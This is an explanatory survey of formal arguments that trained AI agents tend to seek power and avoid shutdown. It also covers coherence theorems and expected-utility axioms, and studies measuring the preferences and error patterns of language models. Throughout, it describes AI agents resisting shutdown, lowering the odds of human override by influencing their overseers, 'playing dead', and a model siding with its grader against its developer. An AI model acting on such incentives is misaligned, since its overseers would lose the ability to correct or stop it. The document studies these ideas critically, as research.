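Turner and Tadepalli get closer to machine learning by considering Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys and other items. The game is hard for learning algorithms because rewards are rare.

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" uses an example from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. A rule that takes the first action with the highest reward is 4-retargetable away from "down", because the reward for "down" can be swapped with the reward for any of the other four. The paper proves the same for a simple learner that tries the actions repeatedly, estimates their rewards and then picks the best. But if the player dies unless it goes down, the theorem implies that most reward functions over actions lead to death.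 The player tends to survive only if the procedure is retargetable over later consequences, such as which room the player ends up in. So before applying the theorem to a network, someone has to find out what a change in reward redirects, such as the network's immediate actions or the later outcomes it reaches.

To study later consequences, they consider the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so if each screen can have its own reward, a perfect planner leaves the room for the vast majority of reward functions. They then consider a case closer to real training, in which a learning algorithm receives a fixed reward for each item the player holds at the end.

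Here the result depends on how well the algorithm explores. DQN, a deep reinforcement-learning method from 2015, can't train a player that leaves the first room, so no choice of item rewards can redirect it. Turner and Tadepalli then imagine an algorithm that can explore three more rooms. A player that stays in the first room can finish with a key or nothing, while one that leaves can also finish with a sword or with both items. They argue that if each item has a different positive reward, a player that stays must get more reward for the key than for the sword, so swapping the two rewards will make it leave to get the sword.

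This argument is looser than the theorem. A sword and a key are worth more than a key alone, so an algorithm that reliably found the best plan would always leave the room. There would then be nothing to swap. The swap matters only for a learner that misses the best plan, and such a learner might miss the sword too. They expect Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that explores much more thoroughly, to be even more retargetable, but this is also an informal judgment.

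They speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, since people want algorithms that can learn many different tasks. In their view, the agents of 2022 posed no danger of this kind only because they couldn't learn the long action sequences needed to resist their designers. They also speculate that different rewards would train different internal goals into an advanced agent. They conjecture that a procedure that gets closer and closer to one with a power-seeking tendency will have the same tendency after some finite time. A proof would help connect optimal policies with trained ones only if it also showed roughly how long the tendency takes to appear.

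### Goals that fit the training data

Training rules out many goals, because an agent with those goals would have behaved differently. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only the goals that remain. Their *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the agent's behavior in training was optimal. In CoinRun, this set includes a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end of the level.

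The trained agent then meets a new situation in which it can shut down or do something else. Shutdown leads to a final state whose reward the agent receives once. The agent can instead reach *recurrent* states, which it can keep coming back to. It visited none of these states in training.

Let $V$ be the expected discounted number of visits to a recurrent state. The proof requires $V>1$. If reaching the state takes $d$ extra steps and the agent can then stay there, $V=\gamma^d/(1-\gamma)$. This is above 1 for $d$ up to 21 when $\gamma=0.9$, and for $d$ up to 458 when $\gamma=0.99$, so more recurrent states meet the condition when the agent is more patient.

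Suppose shutting down is worth 5, and a room the agent can enter immediately is worth 0.3 per step. At $\gamma=0.9$, $V$ is 10 and the room is worth 3 in total, so the agent shuts down. Now swap the two rewards. Shutdown is worth 0.3 and the room is worth 50, so the agent stays on. The same thing happens whenever shutdown is optimal and the rewards are positive, because then

$$V\,r_{\text{off}}\;>\;r_{\text{off}}\;\ge\;V\,r_{\text{room}}\;>\;r_{\text{room}}.$$

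The middle inequality holds because shutdown was optimal before the swap. After the swap, the left-hand side is the value of the room and the right-hand side is the value of shutdown.

If there are $n$ such recurrent states, each goal that favors shutdown has $n$ different swapped versions that favor staying on. The swaps change rewards only in states the agent never visited, so Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the new goals also fit the training data. By Theorem 3.6, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. This lower bound is 50 percent for $n=1$, 90 percent for $n=9$ and 99 percent for $n=99$.

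They list six simplifying assumptions. One is that the numbers of states and actions are finite, which probably matters little. Another is a high discount rate, which is hard to check. Developers choose a discount rate for training, but the trained network's own goal may have a different time horizon.

These theorems also assume that rewards are never negative. Without this assumption, swapping the rewards for two options may not change the agent's choice. Suppose the agent receives a reward of −5 once for shutting down, or −1 per step for ten steps in the room. It shuts down, because −5 is better than −10. After the swap, shutting down gives −1 and staying in the room gives −50, so it still shuts down. Developers sometimes give an agent a negative reward at every step so that it finishes quickly.

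A fourth assumption is that the agent learns a goal, which the proof equates with learning a reward function. The proof also assumes that the agent pursues this goal optimally. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, remarks that the result "moves the idealization from optimality to training-compatibility rather than discharging it." This criticism is fair but, if anything, too generous, because the proof still assumes optimality.

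The most doubtful assumption is that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that, under this assumption, swapping a goal's reward for shutdown with its reward for a recurrent state gives an equally likely goal, so adding recurrent states can make goals that favor shutdown as rare as you like. The draw doesn't have to be uniform, as long as these swaps never change a goal's probability. But what a network learned about being interrupted will probably affect how it treats shutdown in a new situation.

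The last assumption is that the agent can't get from the new situation back to any state it visited in training, but the proof needs the reverse, that the agent can't get from its training states to the new situation. Suppose an agent in training earns 1 per step by working, or 10 in total at $\gamma=0.9$, and never opens a door that leads to the new situation. If the best thing behind the door is a single reward of 5 for shutting down, working is optimal. After the swap, a room behind the door is worth 50, which is better than working even after discounting for the walk. The agent's training behavior is then no longer optimal, so the swapped goal doesn't belong in the compatible set. CoinRun avoids this problem because no move in a training level leads to a test level, but an agent trained on computers connected to the outside world might have it.

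The proof also requires that the agent never shut down in training. If developers trained it to accept shutdown, they would constrain the reward of the shutdown state, and the swap might no longer fit the data. A modeller could restore the result by defining shutdown in a new setting as a new state, but would then have to argue that the network also treats it as new.

### Decision trees and absolute power

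*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, models an agent moving through a finite tree of choices and chance events, without using MDPs or discounted rewards. Each path through the tree ends in one of at least three outcomes, and each strategy gives a *lottery*, a list of probabilities for the outcomes. The agent maximizes the expected value of a random utility function. Swapping the utilities of outcomes doesn't change how probable a function is, no range of functions has zero probability, and the agent is almost certainly not indifferent among all the outcomes. Tarsney uses these conditions to represent ignorance about an agent's goals and doesn't claim that training produces goals this way.

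He defines three strengths of instrumental convergence for a ranking of situations. Offered a choice between two situations, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one (*weak* convergence), more likely to choose it (*strict*), or certain to choose it (*absolute*). The claim must hold for every probability distribution that meets his conditions. He then compares four ways of defining power by the lotteries an agent can bring about:

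| X gives more power than Y if | Convergence |
|---|---|
| X offers all of Y's lotteries and some others | strict |
| X extends Y's lotteries in every direction | absolute |
| X offers all of Y's lotteries and some others, after relabeling the outcomes | weak |
| X extends Y's lotteries in every direction, after relabeling the outcomes | strict |

The definitions without relabeling avoid the dispute about how to weight goals. If an agent can do everything in X that it can do in Y, then X is at least as good for any goal, so it doesn't matter which goals are likely. But such choices are rare, as Tarsney acknowledges, because most actions rule out some options.

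He suggests that survival comes close to including everything that shutdown offers. A dead agent has one lottery left, and a living agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing. But this no longer holds if the agent's goal includes complying with requests to shut down, because it can't comply by staying on and doing nothing.

Tarsney also proves that no convergent goal ranks every pair of situations. Take four outcomes. In situation X, the agent can rule out one outcome and gets one of the other three at random. In situation Y, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, and each of the others then has a probability of 1/6. The better situation depends on how easy the agent is to please:

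| Agent's utilities | Expected utility in X | Expected utility in Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for three outcomes, 0 for the other | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1 for one outcome, 0 for the other three | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A random agent will probably choose X if almost all agents are easy to please, and Y if almost all are hard to please. Both distributions can meet his conditions, so any ranking of X and Y is wrong for one of the distributions. The POWER measure in the 2021 paper does rank every state, but only after someone chooses a distribution over reward functions.

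An agent's behavior is easier to predict if it could gain *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. Absolute power is the best thing it could have for any goal, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Suppose the agent's best outcome is worth 1, and a failed attempt to gain absolute power is worth 0. The agent should try if its chance of success is greater than the utility it expects otherwise. An agent that expects 0.3 needs better than a 30 percent chance, while one that expects 0.95 needs better than 95 percent. This argument is of little use for predicting what agents will do in a world like today's, where nobody can hope for anything like absolute power and seeking power is risky.

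An agent can also have power in this sense without anyone else having less. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are all so meek that they would go along with anyone's suggestion. Each of them has absolute power over the toppings. He leaves open when seeking power means taking it from others. He also notes that an agent might be averse to seeking power, in which case no goal could be absolutely convergent.

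### Oversight as a cost

Clark (August 2026) gives an argument that needs no probability distribution over goals. If people can override an agent, and an override would make it less successful, then a lower chance of an override helps it achieve its goal. For example, if a plan would succeed 90 percent of the time and people stop 5 percent of all runs at random, success falls to 85.5 percent. The argument applies whatever the plan is for, though Clark makes an exception for goals that require the welfare of the people who can override the agent. Even a goal that includes everyone's welfare may not protect human control, because an agent could reduce the chance of an override by influencing the few people in charge without harming anyone.

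The argument applies only to agents that treat their goal as settled and see no value in having the goal or their own mistakes corrected. If the overseers in the example stopped only runs that would have failed, and rescued half of them, the success rate would rise to 92.5 percent and the agent would have a reason to keep its overseers. Clark concedes that there is dispute about how common agents with settled goals of this kind are, and that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size is not enough to predict behavior.

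### Whether good behavior survives a small change

Developers usually have the more practical question of whether an agent that shut down in testing will still do so in a slightly different setting. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) prove two theorems about this in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*.

One result from Gunter and colleagues concerns nearly optimal policies. Suppose that every policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum reaches a shutdown state in at most $N$ steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within $\varepsilon/2$ of the optimum does so in at most $N+1$ steps on average. To measure similarity, they compare the rewards and transition probabilities of states, then those of their successor states, and so on. To apply this result, developers would need to know the reward function the agent nearly maximizes.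 Gunter and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that anyone will ever build nearly optimal agents for real-world goals, but that it may be possible in settings such as chess.

The theorem also requires that no other state closely resembles shutdown. Otherwise an agent could "play dead" by entering a state that looks almost like shutdown but has a small chance of escape. In the proof's example, however, every route that used to lead to shutdown leads to this new state instead. No policy could reach real shutdown, so the example describes a faulty off switch rather than an agent that chooses to deceive anyone.

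Their other theorem needs neither a reward function nor optimality. It takes a fixed network, such as a language model, and treats its internal representations of its inputs, called embeddings, as states and the text fragments it produces as actions. For small enough changes in the embeddings and transition probabilities, the probability of eventual shutdown falls by less than the size of the change multiplied by

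$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\left(1+\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\right)|S_{\text{safe}}|.$$

Here $|S_{\text{safe}}|$ is the number of shutdown states, and $\lambda$ is closer to 1 when the system reaches them more slowly. With one shutdown state and a 10 percent chance of reaching it per step, $\lambda$ is 0.9 and the multiplier is 110. A change of size 0.001 could lower the probability of shutdown by up to 11 percentage points. With a 1 percent chance per step, the multiplier is 10,100, and the same change gives a bound above 1, which rules nothing out. The size of a change also depends on the number of states, which is enormous for a language model. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be too weak for practical use.

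Still, researchers can compare the embeddings of test inputs with those of real inputs. Gunter and colleagues expect more capable models to be better at distinguishing the two, which would move the embeddings further apart and weaken the guarantee, but researchers would see this in the comparison.

Their definition of safety is narrow, since an agent counts as safe if it eventually shuts down, even if it resists for a while first. Giving any agent a 1 in $N$ chance of shutting down at every step would make it shut down after $N$ steps on average, but few people would consider that a solution.

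### Progress or the same difficulty elsewhere

| Result | Assumption removed | Assumption added | Can researchers measure it in a network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and Tadepalli | exact optimality | permuting rewards redirects the agent among outcomes it can reach | in small environments, by retraining with permuted rewards |
| Krakovna and Kramar | training has no effect on which goals count | the agent has a goal, drawn at random from those that fit training | not at present |
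| Tarsney | an MDP with discounted rewards | expected-utility maximization, with a symmetric distribution over goals | consistency of choices, in part; the symmetry represents ignorance |
| Clark | a distribution over goals | a settled goal and no value in correction | in part; Clark lists one test for current methods and three that need new tools |
| Gunter and colleagues, nearly optimal policies | exact optimality and an unchanged environment | a known reward function, and no state that resembles shutdown | only in small environments |
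| Gunter and colleagues, fixed networks | optimality and a reward function | safe behavior in tests, and a very small change afterwards | partly; embeddings are measurable, but the bound may be too weak |

The case for steady progress is strongest for the optimality assumption. After 2022, pointing out that real networks aren't optimal was no longer enough to answer the power-seeking theorems, because satisficers and Boltzmann-rational agents can also tend to seek power. Retargetability is also a property of a training process, so researchers can study it experimentally.

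But to check retargetability case by case, researchers would have to train agents on many reward functions and their permutations and record which agents avoid shutdown. This would already give them the count that the theorem is supposed to provide. The theorem saves work only when researchers can use a symmetry of the environment to predict the effect of a permuted reward without another training run. A maze with two identical halves has such a symmetry, but nobody has identified one for a large language model and the world it works in.

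The weaker assumptions have mostly shifted the difficulty of weighting goals without removing it. Krakovna and Kramar reduce the set of goals but still need a random draw from it. Tarsney's inclusion results and Clark's argument need no such draw, but Tarsney's results apply to few real choices and Clark's argument doesn't give the size of the incentive. The theorem about fixed networks avoids the problem by starting from a network that researchers can test. Gunter and colleagues suggest checking whether its conditions predict stable behavior even when changes are too large for the proof to cover. If they do, the theorem could be a useful source of hypotheses before anyone improves the bound.

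## Expected-utility maximizers and the measured preferences of language models

Tarsney assumes that the agent in his decision trees maximizes expected utility, and Gallow assumes the same of Sia. Developers don't program language models to do that, so anyone who applies those results to a language model needs a reason to think it behaves as if it did. The traditional reason is that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will needlessly give up things it wants, and capable agents won't do this. Researchers have also begun to check this directly, by collecting large numbers of choices from language models and studying how the models fail.

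### Four axioms

The argument starts from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s about preferences over lotteries. Write $X\succeq Y$ if the agent likes $X$ at least as much as $Y$, $X\succ Y$ if it strictly prefers $X$, and $pX+(1-p)Z$ for a gamble that gives $X$ with probability $p$ and otherwise $Z$. The axioms are:

1. *Completeness*: for any $X$ and $Y$, either $X\succeq Y$ or $Y\succeq X$, or both.
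2. *Transitivity*: if $X\succeq Y$ and $Y\succeq Z$, then $X\succeq Z$.
3. *Independence*: if $X\succ Y$, then $pX+(1-p)Z\succ pY+(1-p)Z$ for every $Z$ and every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1.
4. *Continuity*: if $X\succ Y\succ Z$, then some gamble between $X$ and $Z$ is better than $Y$, and another is worse.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $U$ such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

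Suppose an agent prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, and we set the utility of coffee at 1 and of water at 0. If the agent is indifferent between tea for certain and a 70 percent chance of coffee (otherwise water), tea has a utility of 0.7. We can now predict a choice we have never observed, between a 50 percent chance of tea and a 40 percent chance of coffee, with water otherwise in both cases. The agent will take the coffee gamble, because its expected utility is 0.4 and that of the tea gamble is 0.35. The agent doesn't have to calculate these utilities, as long as it chooses as if it did. The theorem doesn't restrict which outcomes the agent likes, and it isn't about losing money.

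### A money pump

The link to losses comes from a separate argument. Suppose a booking agent compares hotel rooms two at a time and picks the one that is better on at least two of three criteria.

| Room | Price | Location | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | worst | middle |
| B | middle | best | worst |
| C | worst | middle | best |

Room A beats room B on price and quiet, B beats C on price and location, and C beats A on location and quiet. An agent that prefers whichever room wins on two of the three criteria will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which violates transitivity. If the agent holds A and will pay a dollar to switch to any room it prefers, a trader can sell it C, then B, then A again. The agent ends up back in room A, three dollars poorer, and the trader can repeat this as often as he likes.

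This simple pump works only on an agent that doesn't look ahead. Suppose the agent knows that the trader will make exactly these three offers in turn, for as long as the agent accepts. It can see that if it swaps C for B, it will go on to swap B for A, and it prefers C to A. So it buys C and stops, one dollar poorer but with a room it prefers. Philosophers have therefore designed pumps for agents that know every offer in advance. Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book has an argument of this kind for each axiom, though the one for Continuity doesn't involve a sure loss and shows only that some agents would pay a fixed price to remove a risk, however tiny.

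Using money pumps to make a forecast about AI requires two claims: that any agent that isn't an expected-utility maximizer can end up with a sure loss, and that advanced AI systems will avoid such a loss. Omohundro relied on this reasoning in *The Basic AI Drives*.

### Any behavior maximizes some utility function

Rohin Shah, a co-author of the 2021 power-seeking paper, argued that the conclusion would be empty even if both claims were true. Take any policy $\pi$, and let $h$ be a complete history of everything the agent observes and does. Define

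$$U_\pi(h)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ would take}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi$ gets a utility of 1 for certain, and no policy can get more. The booking agent that circles from A to C to B to A maximizes a function that gives 1 to exactly that history. A robot that twitches forever likewise maximizes a function that gives 1 to exactly its own history. In its overview of the debate, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, AI Impacts accepts that coherence in this sense is consistent with any behavior.

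The construction works because the modeller can choose what counts as an outcome in the theorem. The booking agent violates Transitivity if an outcome is a room and a bank balance, but not if an outcome is a whole history, because then the agent never faces the same choice twice. The power-seeking theorems had the same weakness, since adding a log of every past action removed the tendency to avoid shutdown.

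A utility function built this way also predicts nothing, because you have to know the behavior before you can write it down. A useful utility function is much shorter than the list of choices it explains. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, so if 500 numbers correctly predict the choice in nearly every pair, we have learned something about the agent. Whether such numbers exist for a particular network is an empirical question.

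*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but objects that it overlooks a connection between the axioms and goals. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, likewise argued that coherence arguments still imply some pressure toward such behavior. In the most concrete version of this reply, the pressure comes from training. Reinforcement learning that scores final results would penalize the booking agent three dollars for every lap, so a preference for circular histories would not survive, even though some utility function rewards it.

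This reply is good, but it assumes that training scores outcomes and that the network comes to care about what is scored, and neither assumption is part of any coherence theorem. Training also removes only waste that is common enough to affect the score. If the trader turns up in one episode in a thousand, a lap costs the agent an average of 0.3 cents per episode. And an agent can satisfy every axiom without having any preferences about the future, like a model that cares only about its grader's approval in the current episode.

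### Preferences with gaps

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, disputed the first of the two claims, that agents who don't maximize expected utility are open to sure losses. He reviewed the results usually cited for it and found that none implies it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't involve losses. Dutch book arguments do, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem, which is about policies that no other policy beats, assumes Completeness and Transitivity.

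Thornley thinks agents can safely violate the completeness axiom. Suppose a museum's purchasing agent doesn't prefer a painting to a new roof, or the roof to the painting. If it is indifferent, it will prefer the painting plus a dollar to the roof. If it still has no preference after the dollar is added, it has what he calls a *preferential gap*. Its choice between the painting and the roof doesn't show whether it is indifferent or has a gap, because it might pick arbitrarily in either case.

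The standard money pump against preferential gaps starts with the agent owning the painting. A dealer offers to swap it for the roof, then offers to swap the roof for the same painting minus a dollar. The agent has no preference against either swap, so it might accept both and lose a dollar. But it can avoid this by never choosing anything strictly worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up the painting, it refuses the painting minus a dollar. Thornley proves that if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, and it knows the coming offers and can predict its own later choices, this rule never makes it act against a preference. The agent still isn't an expected-utility maximizer, because its preferences are incomplete.

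Thornley claims that his rule protects against every money pump for Completeness, but his wording doesn't clearly cover a case he raises against John Wentworth's rival rule, that agents should trade only for something they strictly prefer. Suppose the dealer's second offer is the painting plus a dollar. An agent that keeps the painting at the start misses the extra dollar, but it hasn't broken Thornley's rule because it hasn't turned anything down beforehand. The agent can easily avoid this by discarding any available plan whose result is strictly worse than another's, picking one of the rest and sticking to it. It then never ends up with less than it could have had, and its preferences can stay as incomplete as before.

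Shah's argument that every agent counts as a utility maximizer is compatible with Thornley's argument that some agents don't, because the two define outcomes differently. The museum agent refuses the last swap only because it once owned the painting, so its behavior maximizes some function of whole histories but no function of what it finally owns.

Commenters on Thornley's post disputed his use of the term "coherence theorem", which they thought should cover any proof that derives a property of agents from principles of consistency. One of them also asked him for a realistic example of a powerful, economically useful system with incomplete preferences, and pointed out that an AI could violate an axiom only in situations that never matter. That last point is fair, and it suggests asking how closely an agent satisfies the axioms in the situations it will encounter.

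### Does competition remove exploitable behavior?

Developers and markets surely exert some pressure against systems that lose money for nothing, but that pressure is limited. A money pump needs a trader who knows the agent's preferences, controls the things it wants and is willing to make the offers. Most real exploitation relies on lies, threats or better information, and consistent preferences don't protect against these. Company boards still decide by majority vote after centuries of competition, even though majority voting can produce the same cycle as the booking agent's three criteria.

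Consistency also takes computation and engineering effort. Exact maximization of expected utility is computationally intractable when the agent describes the world in fine detail, so any real system has to approximate it. Engineers who work on removing a harmless inconsistency could have used that time to make the system better at its work.

Competition therefore pushes AI systems toward fewer inconsistencies that cause losses in common situations, which is a weaker prediction than that advanced AI will maximize expected utility. This argument also doesn't answer Thornley's objection, because an agent that handles the gaps in its preferences well isn't exploitable, so competition would not remove those gaps.

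### Fitting utilities to a language model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how closely language models' preferences follow the axioms. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed pairs of these to 23 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (both from 2024), and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked most questions ten times and in both orders.

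They then gave each outcome a mean utility $m$ and a variance $v$, and adjusted these to fit the answers. On their formula, the probability that a model picks outcome $x$ over outcome $y$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have means of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the language model should pick the one with the higher mean 84 percent of the time. The fit to held-out answers improved steadily with model size.

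| Axiom | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | how decisively a model picks the same outcome across orderings | larger models are more decisive |
| Transitivity | how often three outcomes form a cycle | below 1 percent in the largest models |
| Independence and Continuity together | whether a gamble's fitted utility equals the average over its outcomes | the error shrinks as models improve |

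The result on transitivity is strong. If each choice were a coin toss, a quarter of all triples would form cycles. But a model can pass this test without having a goal. A program that always picked the description with more pleasant words, with a fixed rule for ties, would never produce a cycle.

The test of Completeness can't distinguish indifference from the preferential gaps Thornley was worried about. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first, but it consistently took the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model expresses indifference by answering "A" every time, and averaging over both orders does make the fitted utilities more accurate. But an agent with a preferential gap would behave the same way, because a large enough change in the amount would give it a preference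 too. Offering $3,001 would separate the two cases, because an indifferent agent would now prefer the money, while an agent with a gap could still have no preference. Even then, a model whose answers are noisy might look as if it had a gap.

The gambles are a more demanding test. Some were explicit, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. Others were implicit, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election, where the model has to estimate each candidate's chances itself. For the implicit gambles, the correlation between a model's error and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was about −0.68, so models with higher scores tended to have smaller errors. The spacing of the fitted utilities comes from how often the model wavers between two outcomes, and the axioms don't require it to match the spacing implied by the model's gambles. A model could therefore satisfy Independence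 and still do badly here, which makes the improvement more impressive. However, some error remained, and the test doesn't isolate either axiom.

Two further experiments come closer to testing whether models have goals. In one, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire, and checked whether it named the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so more than 60 percent of the time. In the other, the researchers used 20 scenarios in which one state makes another more likely, such as hard work leading to a promotion. Larger models valued the earlier states roughly in proportion to the value of the outcomes they led to. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities absurd, so that hard work reduced the chance of promotion.

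These results support the view that larger models evaluate descriptions of the world more consistently. They don't show what the models would do to bring about the outcomes they rate highly, and models could be equally consistent while preferring very different outcomes. Larger models were more averse to outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, but their attitude to other kinds of power showed no trend with size. They were also less favorable to futures in which their own strongest preferences had reversed. Omohundro and Bostrom would predict this, although Mazeika and colleagues note that it doesn't show models resisting such changes.

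### How stable are the fitted utilities?

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed similar across seven languages, with typing errors, with different wordings and labels, and in the middle of long software-engineering logs. The correlations were high throughout. But they compare average utilities over whole sets of outcomes, so they can stay high even when many pairs of outcomes with similar utilities switch order.

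Another of their experiments suggests the opposite. They told a model to answer as a particular American politician and fitted utilities to the answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. One sentence in the prompt was enough to replace most of the ranking. The experiment wasn't designed to test stability, and a model playing a character may still have preferences of its own. Still, each set of utilities describes the network together with the character it is playing, and a theorem about one agent with one utility function doesn't specify which character it applies to.

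### Errors that repeat and errors that don't

A model that answers single questions consistently may still act inconsistently over a long task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this by giving models the same task at least 30 times and dividing their error into two parts. *Bias* is the error in the average result, and *variance* is the scatter around that average. They define *error-incoherence* as

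$$\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}.$$

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0, and one whose errors all come from scatter scores 1. For a coding task with a single pass-or-fail test, the arithmetic is simple:

| Pass rate | Total error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
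| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

When a model's pass rate improves from 50 percent to 90 percent, its variance falls and it becomes more consistent, but its error-incoherence rises. Error-incoherence describes only the remaining errors, not the model's behavior as a whole.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included science questions, real software bugs and questions about AI safety. On all of them, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter half but about the same accuracy, so the arithmetic in the table can't explain the difference.

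The effect of size was mixed. On a general-knowledge test, larger Qwen3 models made errors that were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but the trend was noisy. Part of any rise may be arithmetic, because incoherence is measured as a share of total error and the larger models made fewer errors. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

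Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. One reason they give is that systems that optimize a fixed objective are vanishingly rare among all systems that change over time. This is another counting argument, and it doesn't show that training is unlikely to find such a system. Functions that correctly add four-digit numbers are also vanishingly rare among possible functions, yet training finds them. They acknowledge that considerable effort could produce an optimizer, and developers are making that effort.

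Scatter can also be reduced. Averaging $E$ answers divides the variance by $E$, which the researchers confirmed with o4-mini. If bias² is 0.02 and variance is 0.08, error-incoherence is 80 percent for single answers and 20 percent for averages of 16. An agent can't average over attempts when an action can't be undone, such as deleting a file, but it can check its work, and the researchers expect other kinds of error correction to help too.

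The experiment tests whether models have a stable set of preferences to describe, which the four axioms assume, but it doesn't test the axioms themselves. On open-ended safety questions, answers varied more when models reasoned for longer, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer nearly every time to a question about being disconnected. This doesn't contradict the cycle rate below 1 percent that Mazeika and colleagues found, because they asked for one-letter answers. But it suggests that consistency in such answers is a poor guide to consistency after long reasoning.

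Low error-incoherence wouldn't have been evidence of a goal either, since a model that can't do a problem may fail the same way every time. High error-incoherence doesn't rule out a goal. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks where they thought the training objective matched what people wanted. They worry that where it doesn't, the mismatch will come to cause most of the error as models improve. The late o3 snapshot suggests how this could happen, since it usually sided with its grader when it believed that the grader and its developer wanted different things. In CoinRun, by contrast, the reward was for reaching the coin, and the network still consistently ran past it. The power-seeking results also allow for noisy choice, because Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers Boltzmann-rational agents, which choose at random but favor better options.

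A test of goals would have to connect the two kinds of experiment. Researchers could fit utilities to a model's short answers, then check whether those utilities predict what it does over hundreds of steps when the preferred outcome takes effort to reach. In the two studies, the open-ended questions about paintings come closest to this, but they take one step and require no effort from the model.

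## Reasoners with unlimited computation

The axioms of expected utility take the probabilities in each lottery as given, but an agent in an unfamiliar world has to work out those probabilities from what it has observed. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff described an ideal way to do this, Solomonoff induction. Marcus Hutter later combined it with a rule for choosing actions to define the agent AIXI. Both require unlimited computation, which no trained network has.

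### Predicting with every program at once

Solomonoff induction treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data and trusts short programs more. Imagine a universal machine $U$, one that can run any program, and feed it coin tosses as its program. It reads a particular program of $\ell$ bits with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. The probability that the machine's output starts with the string $x$ is

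$$\xi(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ starts with }x}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

You predict the next bit by comparing $\xi$ for $x$ followed by 0 with $\xi$ for $x$ followed by 1. Suppose the data so far are 010101. A program that repeats 01 forever might take 10 bits, and one that prints 010101 and then only 1s might take 15. The first has 32 times the weight of the second, so if these were the only two candidates, the probability that the next bit is 0 would be 32/33, or about 97 percent. If the next bit is 1 instead, the first program is ruled out and only the second remains.

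The length of the shortest program for something is its Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$. Let $\mu$ be the process that really generates the bits, which can involve chance as long as a program can simulate it. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives Solomonoff's central result for sequences of 0s and 1s:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb E_\mu\!\left[\big(\xi(0\mid x_{<t})-\mu(0\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right]\;\le\;\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)+c.$$

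Each term is the squared difference between the predicted and the true probability that bit $t$ is 0, given the bits before it, and $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $\mu$. The sum has infinitely many terms but is finite, so the differences must shrink toward zero. Hutter concluded that the problem of predicting sequences had been solved, apart from computing time.

For a complicated process, though, the bound allows many errors. If $K(\mu)$ is a billion bits (125 megabytes), the total squared error can reach about 350 million. A prediction that is certain and wrong has a squared error of 1, so the predictor could make roughly 350 million of those, or it could instead give even odds 1.4 billion times when the outcome was certain. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, an earlier paper by Hutter, says that the result justifies the method for "long sequences of low complexity".

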